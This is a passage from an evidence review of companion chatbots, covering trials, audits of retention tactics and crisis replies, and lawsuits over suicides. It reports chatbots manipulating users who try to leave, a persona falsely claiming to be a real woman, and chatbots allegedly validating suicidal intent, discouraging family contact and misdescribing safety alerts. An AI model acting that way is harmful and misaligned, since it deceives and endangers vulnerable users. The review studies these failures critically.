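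Sahandi and Banks found that people who felt closer to their AI were also more likely to think it had feelings, but their survey couldn't show which came first. The trial shows that talking every day to a model that claims to have feelings can make people feel closer to it and believe its claim a little more.

The single session had no such effect on beliefs, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the effect requires repeated conversations. That may be right, but they questioned the single-session group a month after its only chat and the other group right after its last one, so they might have missed a change that lasted only a day or two after a single conversation.

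### Memory made little difference

Users and developers often assume that people come to like a companion chatbot because it remembers them. In the trial, half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember, these participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot started afresh every day.

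Memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on mental health. It moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious, but warmth had a much larger effect on both. Warmth even created an illusion of memory, since people whose chatbot remembered nothing rated it 13 points more personalised if it was relationship-seeking.

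Memory may matter more over a year than over a month, and more to people who have chosen a companion than to people paid to debate policy. For now, though, the result weakens the case for protecting users by restricting what chatbots remember. It also suggests that adding memory would do little to strengthen people's attachment to a companion, which researchers would need to do in the experiment De Freitas proposed before testing how people respond when it expresses distress.

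### No benefit to well-being

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Unlike the result for Replika and word games, this null result is precise, so any average effect of warmth on emotional health over a month of short chats is tiny.

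People who talked about their own lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to −0.01). Compared with people who had only one session, those who talked about personal matters were about the same, while those who debated politics were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a cause of harm. That interpretation relies on a comparison between the two trials, to which people weren't randomly assigned. It also relies on an estimate of 0.09 that is far from the middle of its printed interval of 0.08 to 0.25, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.

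The four-week trial also had no group without AI. It shows that a warm chatbot is no better for people's health than a cold one, but not whether either is better than an activity without AI, such as a walk. Llama-3.1-70B is also much less capable than today's assistants, which might be better at giving support or creating attachment.

### Imagined chats

In some experiments, participants don't use a chatbot at all. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes two such experiments by Shaphali Gupta and colleagues. In one, 167 students imagined feeling lonely, read about a chatbot that was either very empathetic or not, and rated how they expected to feel. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better mental health but weaker ties to other people. In the other, 350 students imagined either texting a chatbot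 or seeing it beside them in their room through augmented reality. The expected effects were stronger among those who imagined it in the room.

These experiments don't justify the headline, because none of the students talked to a chatbot or lost touch with a friend. They reported their own theories about chatbots, and it is a familiar theory that a perfect digital friend makes people neglect their real ones. The random assignment shows only that changing the chatbot's description changed the students' predictions.

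The students' predictions might be correct, but there is good reason to doubt them. Even people who had talked to Kirk and colleagues' chatbot couldn't judge from the first conversation how they would feel about it a month later, and the students had less to go on because they had only read a paragraph. Gupta's team also analysed online posts in which some users said they were neglecting friends for a chatbot. Unlike the predictions, those posts describe something that happened, though they can't show how often it does.

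### Relief in minutes, no gain in weeks

A companion chatbot can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without making them much less lonely over a month. Suppose that a chat each evening lowers a person's loneliness by 10 points out of 100 for two hours. Their average loneliness over a 16-hour day then falls by 10 × 2 / 16, or 1.25 points. They would notice the relief every evening and could truthfully tell an interviewer that the chatbot helps, but their score on a questionnaire about how they have generally felt would barely change. De Freitas's week-long experiment is consistent with this explanation, because each day's chat brought relief but the relief didn't build up.

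The relief may also shrink with repetition. Kirk and colleagues asked the people who discussed personal matters about their mood just before and after each conversation. Relationship-seeking models improved it by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones on average, but their benefit declined by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. De Freitas saw no such decline over a week, but that may have been too short to detect one.

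Some of the remaining conflict arises because the trials compared companions with different things. In short experiments, companions brought relief compared with YouTube or doing nothing. The two largest month-long trials compared chatbots with other chatbots, so they would have missed any benefit or harm that all the versions shared. Only the trial with word games tested an ordinary companion against an activity without AI for several weeks, and it was too small to detect a modest effect.

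None of these trials provides much evidence about heavy users, who cause the most concern. Participants were mostly volunteers who spent 5 or 10 minutes a day with a chatbot that researchers had picked for them, which leaves plenty of time for friends. Zhang and colleagues spent a year, rather than a month, following people who had chosen Character.AI themselves, but they did not use random assignment. It would be hard to justify assigning lonely people to spend hours a day with a companion chatbot. Researchers could instead recruit people who already do and pay a randomly chosen half of them to stop for a month or two. That would test the compensation and displacement accounts in heavy users.

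## Audits of retention tactics and crisis replies

An audit tests products as people find them, whereas participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials talked to a chatbot that the researchers had adjusted. Auditors pose as users or send scripted messages, record the replies and count how often a behaviour appears. This shows what a product does, but not how a real user would feel or what they would do next, so audits are most useful alongside experiments.

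### What companions reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited what six companion apps do when a user leaves. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. Apps therefore often get a warning before a user leaves.

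In the audit, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times per app, starting afresh each time, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The rates of manipulative replies were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%.

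The team then tested most of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Times seen in 1,000 audited replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
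|---|---|---|---|
| Kind goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| User is leaving too soon | 128 | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Leaving will hurt the companion (guilt) | 79 | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 74 | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| User will miss something | 58 | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Companion physically holds the user back | 50 | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Companion ignores the farewell | 12 | Not tested | Not tested |

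The 1,000 replies are those from the five apps other than Flourish, and some used more than one tactic.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the kind goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", comes from the hint that the user would miss something. The figure is so large partly because people sent almost no messages after a kind goodbye. The hint kept people 82 seconds longer. That is little time for a user to lose on one evening, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a companion does this every night.

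The audit doesn't show that companies designed these replies. The most common tactic was a reply like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at a party. It was also one of the least effective, which we would not expect if companies had tuned their farewells to keep people chatting. On Character.AI, a companion may be possessive because the user who wrote it wanted it to be. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training. Flourish does show that a companion can let users leave without trying to keep them.

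### Curiosity, anger and good manners

In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, those who got the hint were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, at 68 out of 100 against 51. Both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, at about 57, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on much of a bond.

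Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the pushier replies, but not why they stayed longer, which fits a quick retort before leaving. When Jessie pleaded, one participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the person wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

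The experiment is good evidence that the replies delayed people, but weaker evidence about why, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but couldn't assign the feelings people had in response. The comparison also exaggerates the role of emotion, because a kind goodbye closes a conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" makes it hard not to ask "What is it?" A neutral question might have held people nearly as long.

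Guilt explained none of the effect, but the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same Replika for two years might well feel guilty, so the result doesn't rule out De Freitas's later proposal that companions exploit people's urge to care for them.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 when the companion held the user back, 70 when it used guilt, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint. The hint, which kept people longest, therefore put them off no more than a neutral goodbye, and a company that watched only usage and complaints would have little reason to remove it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the same research, adds that curiosity does less to keep people when they suspect manipulation.

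### Daily rewards and break-ups

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu in November 2025. A researcher followed a script in each app, and the team annotated recordings of the sessions, counting 276 dark patterns, or designs that steer users to benefit the company at their expense. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and levels that tracked the "relationship" unlocked features such as more intimacy. Linky also had slot-machine games.

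When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, most companions expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's reply began, "Wait, please don't go!" The test used only one such message per app, so it can't show how often a companion responds this way. The total of 276 also depends on what the annotators counted. In the most open-ended category, they disagreed about 11 of 89 cases, including some in-app advertisements that might be ordinary marketing. The daily rewards are easier to judge because every user gets them, whatever the language model writes.

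These audits cover the first minutes or days of use. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) covers longer relationships through interviews with 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman tried to leave a companion based on a mentally ill character from a book, it threatened to kill itself. Interviews can't show how common such exchanges are, but a four-message audit is too short to capture them.

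### A hundred models from 2023 to 2025

Companions may also change when their underlying language models do. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20).

The trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4.1 may have made consistent errors, such as mistaking fluent writing for warmth. The trend also counts every model equally, however many people used it. Its cause is unclear, because training on people's quick ratings would produce such a rise, but so would a deliberate decision to make assistants friendlier.

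Excessive agreement seems to have followed a different course. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. All of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, but this imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77). In Kirk and colleagues' steered model, warmth and sycophancy rose together. Companies across the industry may have made models warmer without making them agree more, although the two studies used different prompts and cover different years.

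*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that when users described problematic behaviour, leading models endorsed it 47% of the time. The models also sided with users too often in disputes where a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. Such support could make it harder for a lonely person to make up with a friend after a quarrel.

### Tests of companionship

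*INTIMA* tests how models respond to people who are already becoming attached. Its 368 prompts are based on Reddit users' accounts of their AI companions and cover behavior such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. A language model then labels each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as human-like claims or attempts to keep the user talking, and traits that set boundaries, such as pointing the user to other people.

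All four models tested in 2025 encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. The models rarely suggested that AI was better than human company. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they described loneliness or distress. In those cases, o3-mini set more. These models are now old, and the labels are debatable. For example, a follow-up question can count as an attempt to retain the user, though good listeners also ask follow-up questions.

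Counting warm phrases can't separate good support from bad. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart using 20-turn conversations between 28 models and 500 simulated users. The simulated users confided more when a chatbot showed that it had understood them, and withdrew when it judged, lectured or hurried them. In one example, a woman who is frightened of getting married answers only "mm" when a chatbot warmly calls her fear normal and predicts a happy marriage, but says more when a chatbot recognises that she fears losing control over her life.

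The most common failure was warmth without substance, such as empty encouragement. Three models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, which is a bad sign for companion apps that use similar models. GPT-4o came second to last in both English and Chinese, although thousands of people had campaigned to keep it. Perhaps they valued its warmth even though it did little to help them, or perhaps the benchmark doesn't measure something that real users notice. The results can't show which explanation is right, because no people took part in the scoring as users or judges. The benchmark also leaves out users in acute crisis.

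### The first reply to someone in crisis

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) summarises the audits of 2025, which mostly scored a single reply. McBain and colleagues put 30 questions related to suicide to several models. The models consistently declined to answer the riskiest questions directly, but their answers didn't grow more cautious as the risk increased. Moore and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people with mental health symptoms. The models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the descriptions on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists.

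Newer models rarely miss an open statement of suicidal thoughts, which is the most basic failure. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line. Replika's answer of "it would, yes" to a suicidal user, which Laestadius and colleagues found in old forum posts, is therefore a poor guide to how a current assistant would respond.

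It may be a better guide to some companion apps. Nepal's team tested general-purpose models through the developer interface, without the persona instructions that companion apps add. Such instructions could weaken a model's crisis replies, and an app's own safety filters could strengthen them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) shows that at least one relevant behaviour, excessive agreement, depends on how people access the model. Neither of the large crisis audits of 2026 included Replika or Character.AI.

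### When the user turns down help

People in a crisis often refuse help, so Nepal and colleagues had their simulated user decline each referral, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

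A chatbot that keeps offering help doesn't necessarily provide good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but rarely asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had moved on, whereas the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Repeated crisis messages also make things worse for some users, as one person reported on a Reddit forum after a companion chatbot switched to sending them.

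Two other results are more clearly troubling. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could deepen dependence during a crisis. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from getting it. Suicide prevention trainers teach volunteers to ask about such obstacles, because a person who can't afford a therapist needs a different answer from one who fears being sent to hospital.

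The script used the same refusals every time, whereas real people explain themselves or change their minds. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) addresses part of this problem by varying how openly simulated teenagers talk about their troubles and how they react to a chatbot's suggestions.

### Hints spread over a long conversation

Models are much worse at responding to indirect signs of distress than to explicit ones. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another test, the user hinted at suicide through cultural references during 15-turn conversations. GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

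In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. This matters for companion chatbots because their most attached users have the longest conversations.

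Peart and colleagues studied a different difficulty, putting scattered clues together. They wrote a conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. None of the signs amounted to a crisis alone, but together they were worrying. In one version, the user mentioned all five in the 21st message, while in the other, the user mentioned them at different points in the conversation. Three mental health support workers had decided what a good reply would be, from suggesting support to putting the task aside.

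In more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26% to 59% of the time when the signs came together, and only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it 68% to 97% and 59% to 87% of the time. Both versions were the same length, so length can't explain the gap. A test that puts all the signs in one message would have made most of these models look far safer than they were in the more natural conversation.

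The Claude models connected the clues fairly well, so a general flaw in language models can't be the whole explanation. But the same company's models were among the quickest to stop recommending outside help in Nepal's audit, so the safest chatbot in one test may do poorly in another. Experts don't fully agree on what makes a good reply either. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the person talking or considering their culture.

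## Deaths and injuries in court filings and case reports

Unlike audits, which use simulated users, court filings describe real people who came to harm, often after months of conversation with a chatbot. But the complaint and the company's answer each give one side's account and quote the chats that support it. A judge who lets a case continue hasn't found the allegations true, because at that stage judges generally assume they are and decide only whether the law would then offer a remedy. No court has yet found, in any of the cases below, that a chatbot caused a death.

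Suicide rarely has a single cause, and most people who think about it do not die by it. Anyone in the United States having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar crisis lines.

| Person | Chatbot | Main source of the public account | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, thirties | Chai | Chat records from his widow | Press reports, 2023 |
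| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | Complaint | Settlement, January 2026 |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, 76 | Meta's "Big sis Billie" | His family and chat records | Press reports, 2025 |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Complaint and OpenAI's answer | Pending in San Francisco |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | ChatGPT | Complaint | Pending in San Francisco |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini | Complaint | Filed in March 2026 |
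| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | Complaint and his father's account | Pending in San Francisco |
| "Emma", 13, who survived | Gemini | Complaint | Filed in November 2026 |

### Chai and Character.AI

The Belgian man died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a Chai character called Eliza. His widow showed the chat records to journalists. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that he could sacrifice himself in exchange for AI saving the planet. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company began adding a supportive note when conversations turned to unsafe subjects. The records are good evidence that the chatbot encouraged a dangerous idea, but he was already in distress, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

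Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. According to her complaint, he had become intensely attached to a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones* and had withdrawn from other people. The complaint quotes their last exchange, in which he said he was coming home to the character and it asked him to come soon. Neither message mentions suicide, so on their own they could pass for role-play. But Garcia alleges that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts before. If so, the chatbot failed to connect signs from different parts of a conversation, as most models did in Peart and colleagues' audit.

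Character.AI argued that its chatbots' replies were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, which left the question open. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not about the ideas in the conversations. The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) goes further than the ruling did.

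The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence about what caused Setzer's death.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, becoming the first state to sue a companion chatbot company. Its attorney general accuses the company of marketing the app as harmless entertainment while exposing children to conversations that encouraged self-harm. Under consumer protection law, a state can win by showing that a company misled people or treated them unfairly, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits but not a state's effort to enforce its laws, although a state that wins money may have to wait with the other creditors.

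### The man who went to meet a Meta persona

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had started having episodes of confusion in early 2025, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. According to chat records his family showed Reuters, the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York where he could visit. His family tried to stop him from going. He fell on his way to catch a train, injuring his head and neck, and died on March 28, 2025, after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death to Reuters.

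The cause is easier to trace here than in the suicides. He made the journey because the chatbot had told him someone was waiting for him, and he believed it. The fall was an accident that could have happened on any trip, but the case shows that a chatbot's false claim to be human can lead to injury even when the user isn't suicidal or unhappy. Many users who bond with a chatbot know that it is a program, but a confused person may not. A label at the top of the screen is little help if the messages contradict it.

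### Adam Raine and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, who lived in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it, and he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone. This is the best documented of the cases because their complaint, filed in August 2025, quotes the conversations at length.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January it also gave him information about suicide methods. The Raines allege that it told him his family didn't understand him as it did, and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. When he wrote that he wanted his family to notice what he was planning and intervene, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep the signs hidden. This may be the most important exchange in the complaint, because he was describing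 a way someone might have stopped him.

OpenAI answered in court that November. A full reading of the chat history, it said, shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company made several points:

- ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.
- He had told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.
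- He said he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.
- He had got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.
- He said he had reached out to people he trusted, who ignored him.
- Its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The 100 referrals are consistent with the complaint. Over seven months, they come to about one every two days, so the chatbot could also have sent the replies that his parents quote. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and discourage someone from talking to their mother in another, and the second message may undo much of the good of the first.

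His earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger argument for OpenAI, because they make it harder to say that he would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. However, they also made him the kind of user the safeguards were supposed to protect. The terms-of-use argument is the weakest on causation, because a rule that a 16-year-old in crisis was unlikely to think about couldn't have protected him, whatever its effect on the company's legal duties.

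The Raines also blame decisions OpenAI made before and during the conversations. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that their lawyers expect to prove that the company rushed its chatbot to market. The family alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody acted. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that the company already had technology that could block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If internal records confirm this, the case will no longer depend only on how Adam's chats are interpreted.

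### From 12 suits to 33

In *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the request to group the suits, while Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and the bank suing in another case opposed it. The order also paused most work on the cases, including that of the first family to sue, until the court system assigned a judge.

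The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the first eight cases: Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). It warns that its summary comes from the plaintiffs' own motion. Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions.

Stephanie Gray, the mother of Austin Gordon, filed one of the 12 cases in January 2026. Her son had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT before police found him dead in November 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT presented death to him as peaceful, and she calls the product "inherently dangerous". Gordon was 40, so parental controls and age checks would not have protected him. He died about two months after OpenAI published plans to improve its replies to people in crisis, but the company had not yet made all of the improvements,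 so his death doesn't show that they failed.

More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a June 2026 suit in which a mother attributes her 24-year-old daughter's death to the chatbot's design. At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 suits by December 1. The number of suits depends on lawyers and publicity as well as on harm.

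#### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, he had no history of mental health problems, and police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations over three months that persuaded him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

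His case differs from Adam Raine's because OpenAI can't easily cite years of earlier suicidal thoughts. But the lack of another known cause is weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. In a 2018 report on 27 US states, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that more than half of the people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition. Teenagers can hide distress from their families, and some already in distress look for philosophy about suffering.

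The count of 32 words doesn't show who introduced the subject. A bright teenager might ask about eudaimonia, get a long answer and keep asking, and uses of the word would soon add up. The transcripts could settle this, because they record who first connected the subject with suffering or death.

Most of the earlier suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Habib died more than two months later, so at least some of his conversations were probably with a newer model. If so, retiring GPT-4o did not end the problem his family describes.

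### The suits over Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025. According to his father's complaint, filed in March 2026, Google's Gemini convinced him that he was on a secret mission to free a conscious AI that was his wife, and he attempted an attack near Miami's airport. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. As in Raine's case, both accounts of the transcript could be accurate.

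The newest case concerns a girl who survived. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that the parents of a 13-year-old sued Google on November 4, 2026, over chats she had on a school-issued computer. She is called Emma in *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by EdTech Law Center, a firm that represents her. She was not looking for a companion when Gemini's "AI Mode" appeared in her search results, but by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

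Her lawyers allege that Gemini led her to believe she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her death and coached her to hide her distress. Google sent no alert to her parents or the school. Separate monitoring software had been set up wrongly, so it was still sending warnings to a school counsellor who had left nine months earlier. The counsellor contacted the family. Her mother, who was away, logged in to the account and saw what was happening, and her father reached her in time.

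Emma had asked Gemini how to stop her "addiction" to asking AI questions, so she herself described difficulty cutting down. Gemini isn't a companion app, which suggests that companion apps may not be the only chatbots that cause such problems. But we can't tell from her case what made her unwell. A girl who is becoming depressed may start chatting late into the night, and both the lack of sleep and the chatbot's replies could make her worse.

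EdTech Law Center also cites tests by KORA, a non-profit research group, in which the Gemini model released that December failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed three. The tests are evidence that Google could have known about the risk, but they don't show what the model wrote to Emma.

### Four kinds of alleged conduct

The complaints describe similar behaviour by different companies' chatbots. This may be partly because the same few law firms wrote many of the complaints, but the quoted messages come from the chats.

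**Validating despair.** In the early hours of the day he died, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time for him to end his life. It replied with approval and praise, according to chat messages from the case quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Sycophancy is especially dangerous here because a chatbot that usually agrees with users may also agree with one who feels hopeless.

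Raine's and Emma's families both allege that a chatbot **discouraged contact with family**. This is worse than failing to recommend help, because a relative who knows about the danger can stay with the person, remove hazards and drive them to a hospital. The Raines' complaint suggests how this might happen without any plan to isolate the user. A chatbot that talks like the one friend who understands the user can easily imply that other people don't.

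**Giving harmful information.** Several families allege that chatbots answered questions they should have refused. The companies can reasonably reply that the facts themselves are available elsewhere, but a website doesn't tailor its answers to a person or encourage that person while answering.

In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines wrote that ChatGPT drew their son further into despair "where a trusted human may have responded with concern". The comparison is fair. A good friend would stop helping with a suicide plan, but would probably also stay in touch and call someone. A chatbot that simply ends the conversation does only the first of these.

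The suicide of a 29-year-old American woman in February 2025 does not follow these patterns. She had talked to a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry for months, and her parents found the conversations five months after her death. The chatbot had told her to seek more help, but it had no way to alert anyone.

### Defective design

Most of the families say the chatbots are defective products. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful. In California, plaintiffs can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the Raines do, or that the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

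The petition to the San Francisco Superior Court lists five alleged defects: a memory that collects intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, replies that keep the conversation going, and constant availability that can replace other people. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, a warmer manner increased attachment, while memory made little difference. The trial didn't involve people in crisis. For them, a chatbot's memory of earlier suicidal thoughts might be a safeguard if it led the chatbot to respond more carefully.

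Suing over design also helps plaintiffs avoid a dispute about free speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts asking whether a feature works like the safeguards, defaults and warnings that product law already covers, without deciding whether software as a whole is a product. A claim that an app should end its role-play when a child mentions suicide is about a feature. Habib's case may be harder to win than Emma's because a claim that the app should not have discussed nihilism comes much closer to being about ideas.

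The companies' best reply is that the features have benefits. Someone who can't sleep may be glad that a chatbot is always available, and some users credit one with keeping them alive. A court that weighs risks against benefits has to consider those people too. The plaintiffs could show that a safer version of ChatGPT was possible, for example one that was just as warm but never helped anyone hide a suicide plan. They don't need to show that ChatGPT should not exist.

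### Failing to warn and the duty to warn

In a *failure to warn* claim, plaintiffs argue that the company should have told users and parents about the product's risks. OpenAI said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Adam Raine had died in April, so his parents would have to show that the company knew or should have known this before he died.

In a *duty to warn* claim, the plaintiff argues that the company should have alerted someone about a particular person. Since a ruling in the 1970s, therapists in California have had a duty to protect identifiable people from a dangerous patient. That duty is based on the relationship between therapist and patient, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot company has a similar duty.

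In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose gunman had consulted ChatGPT beforehand, OpenAI says it has no such duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what he planned. That argument is harder to make in Joshua Enneking's case. His family's complaint says that ChatGPT told him only "imminent plans with specifics" would go to the authorities, and that nobody came after he later gave it specifics.

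If this account is right, ChatGPT described a safety system that either didn't exist or didn't work, and someone who half wants to be stopped might rely on it. A duty to alert someone about every user who shows signs of planning suicide would cover about 1.2 million users a week, by OpenAI's estimate. Many of those alerts would be mistaken, and some people would stop confiding in anyone if they expected the police to arrive.

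Some families also rely on *negligence per se*, under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. The petition cites California's criminal laws on manslaughter and on aiding or encouraging suicide. The suicide law requires deliberate help, and it is unclear whose intention would count when a language model wrote the words. That question remains untested as of December 2026, as does most of the law in these cases.

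### State lawsuits

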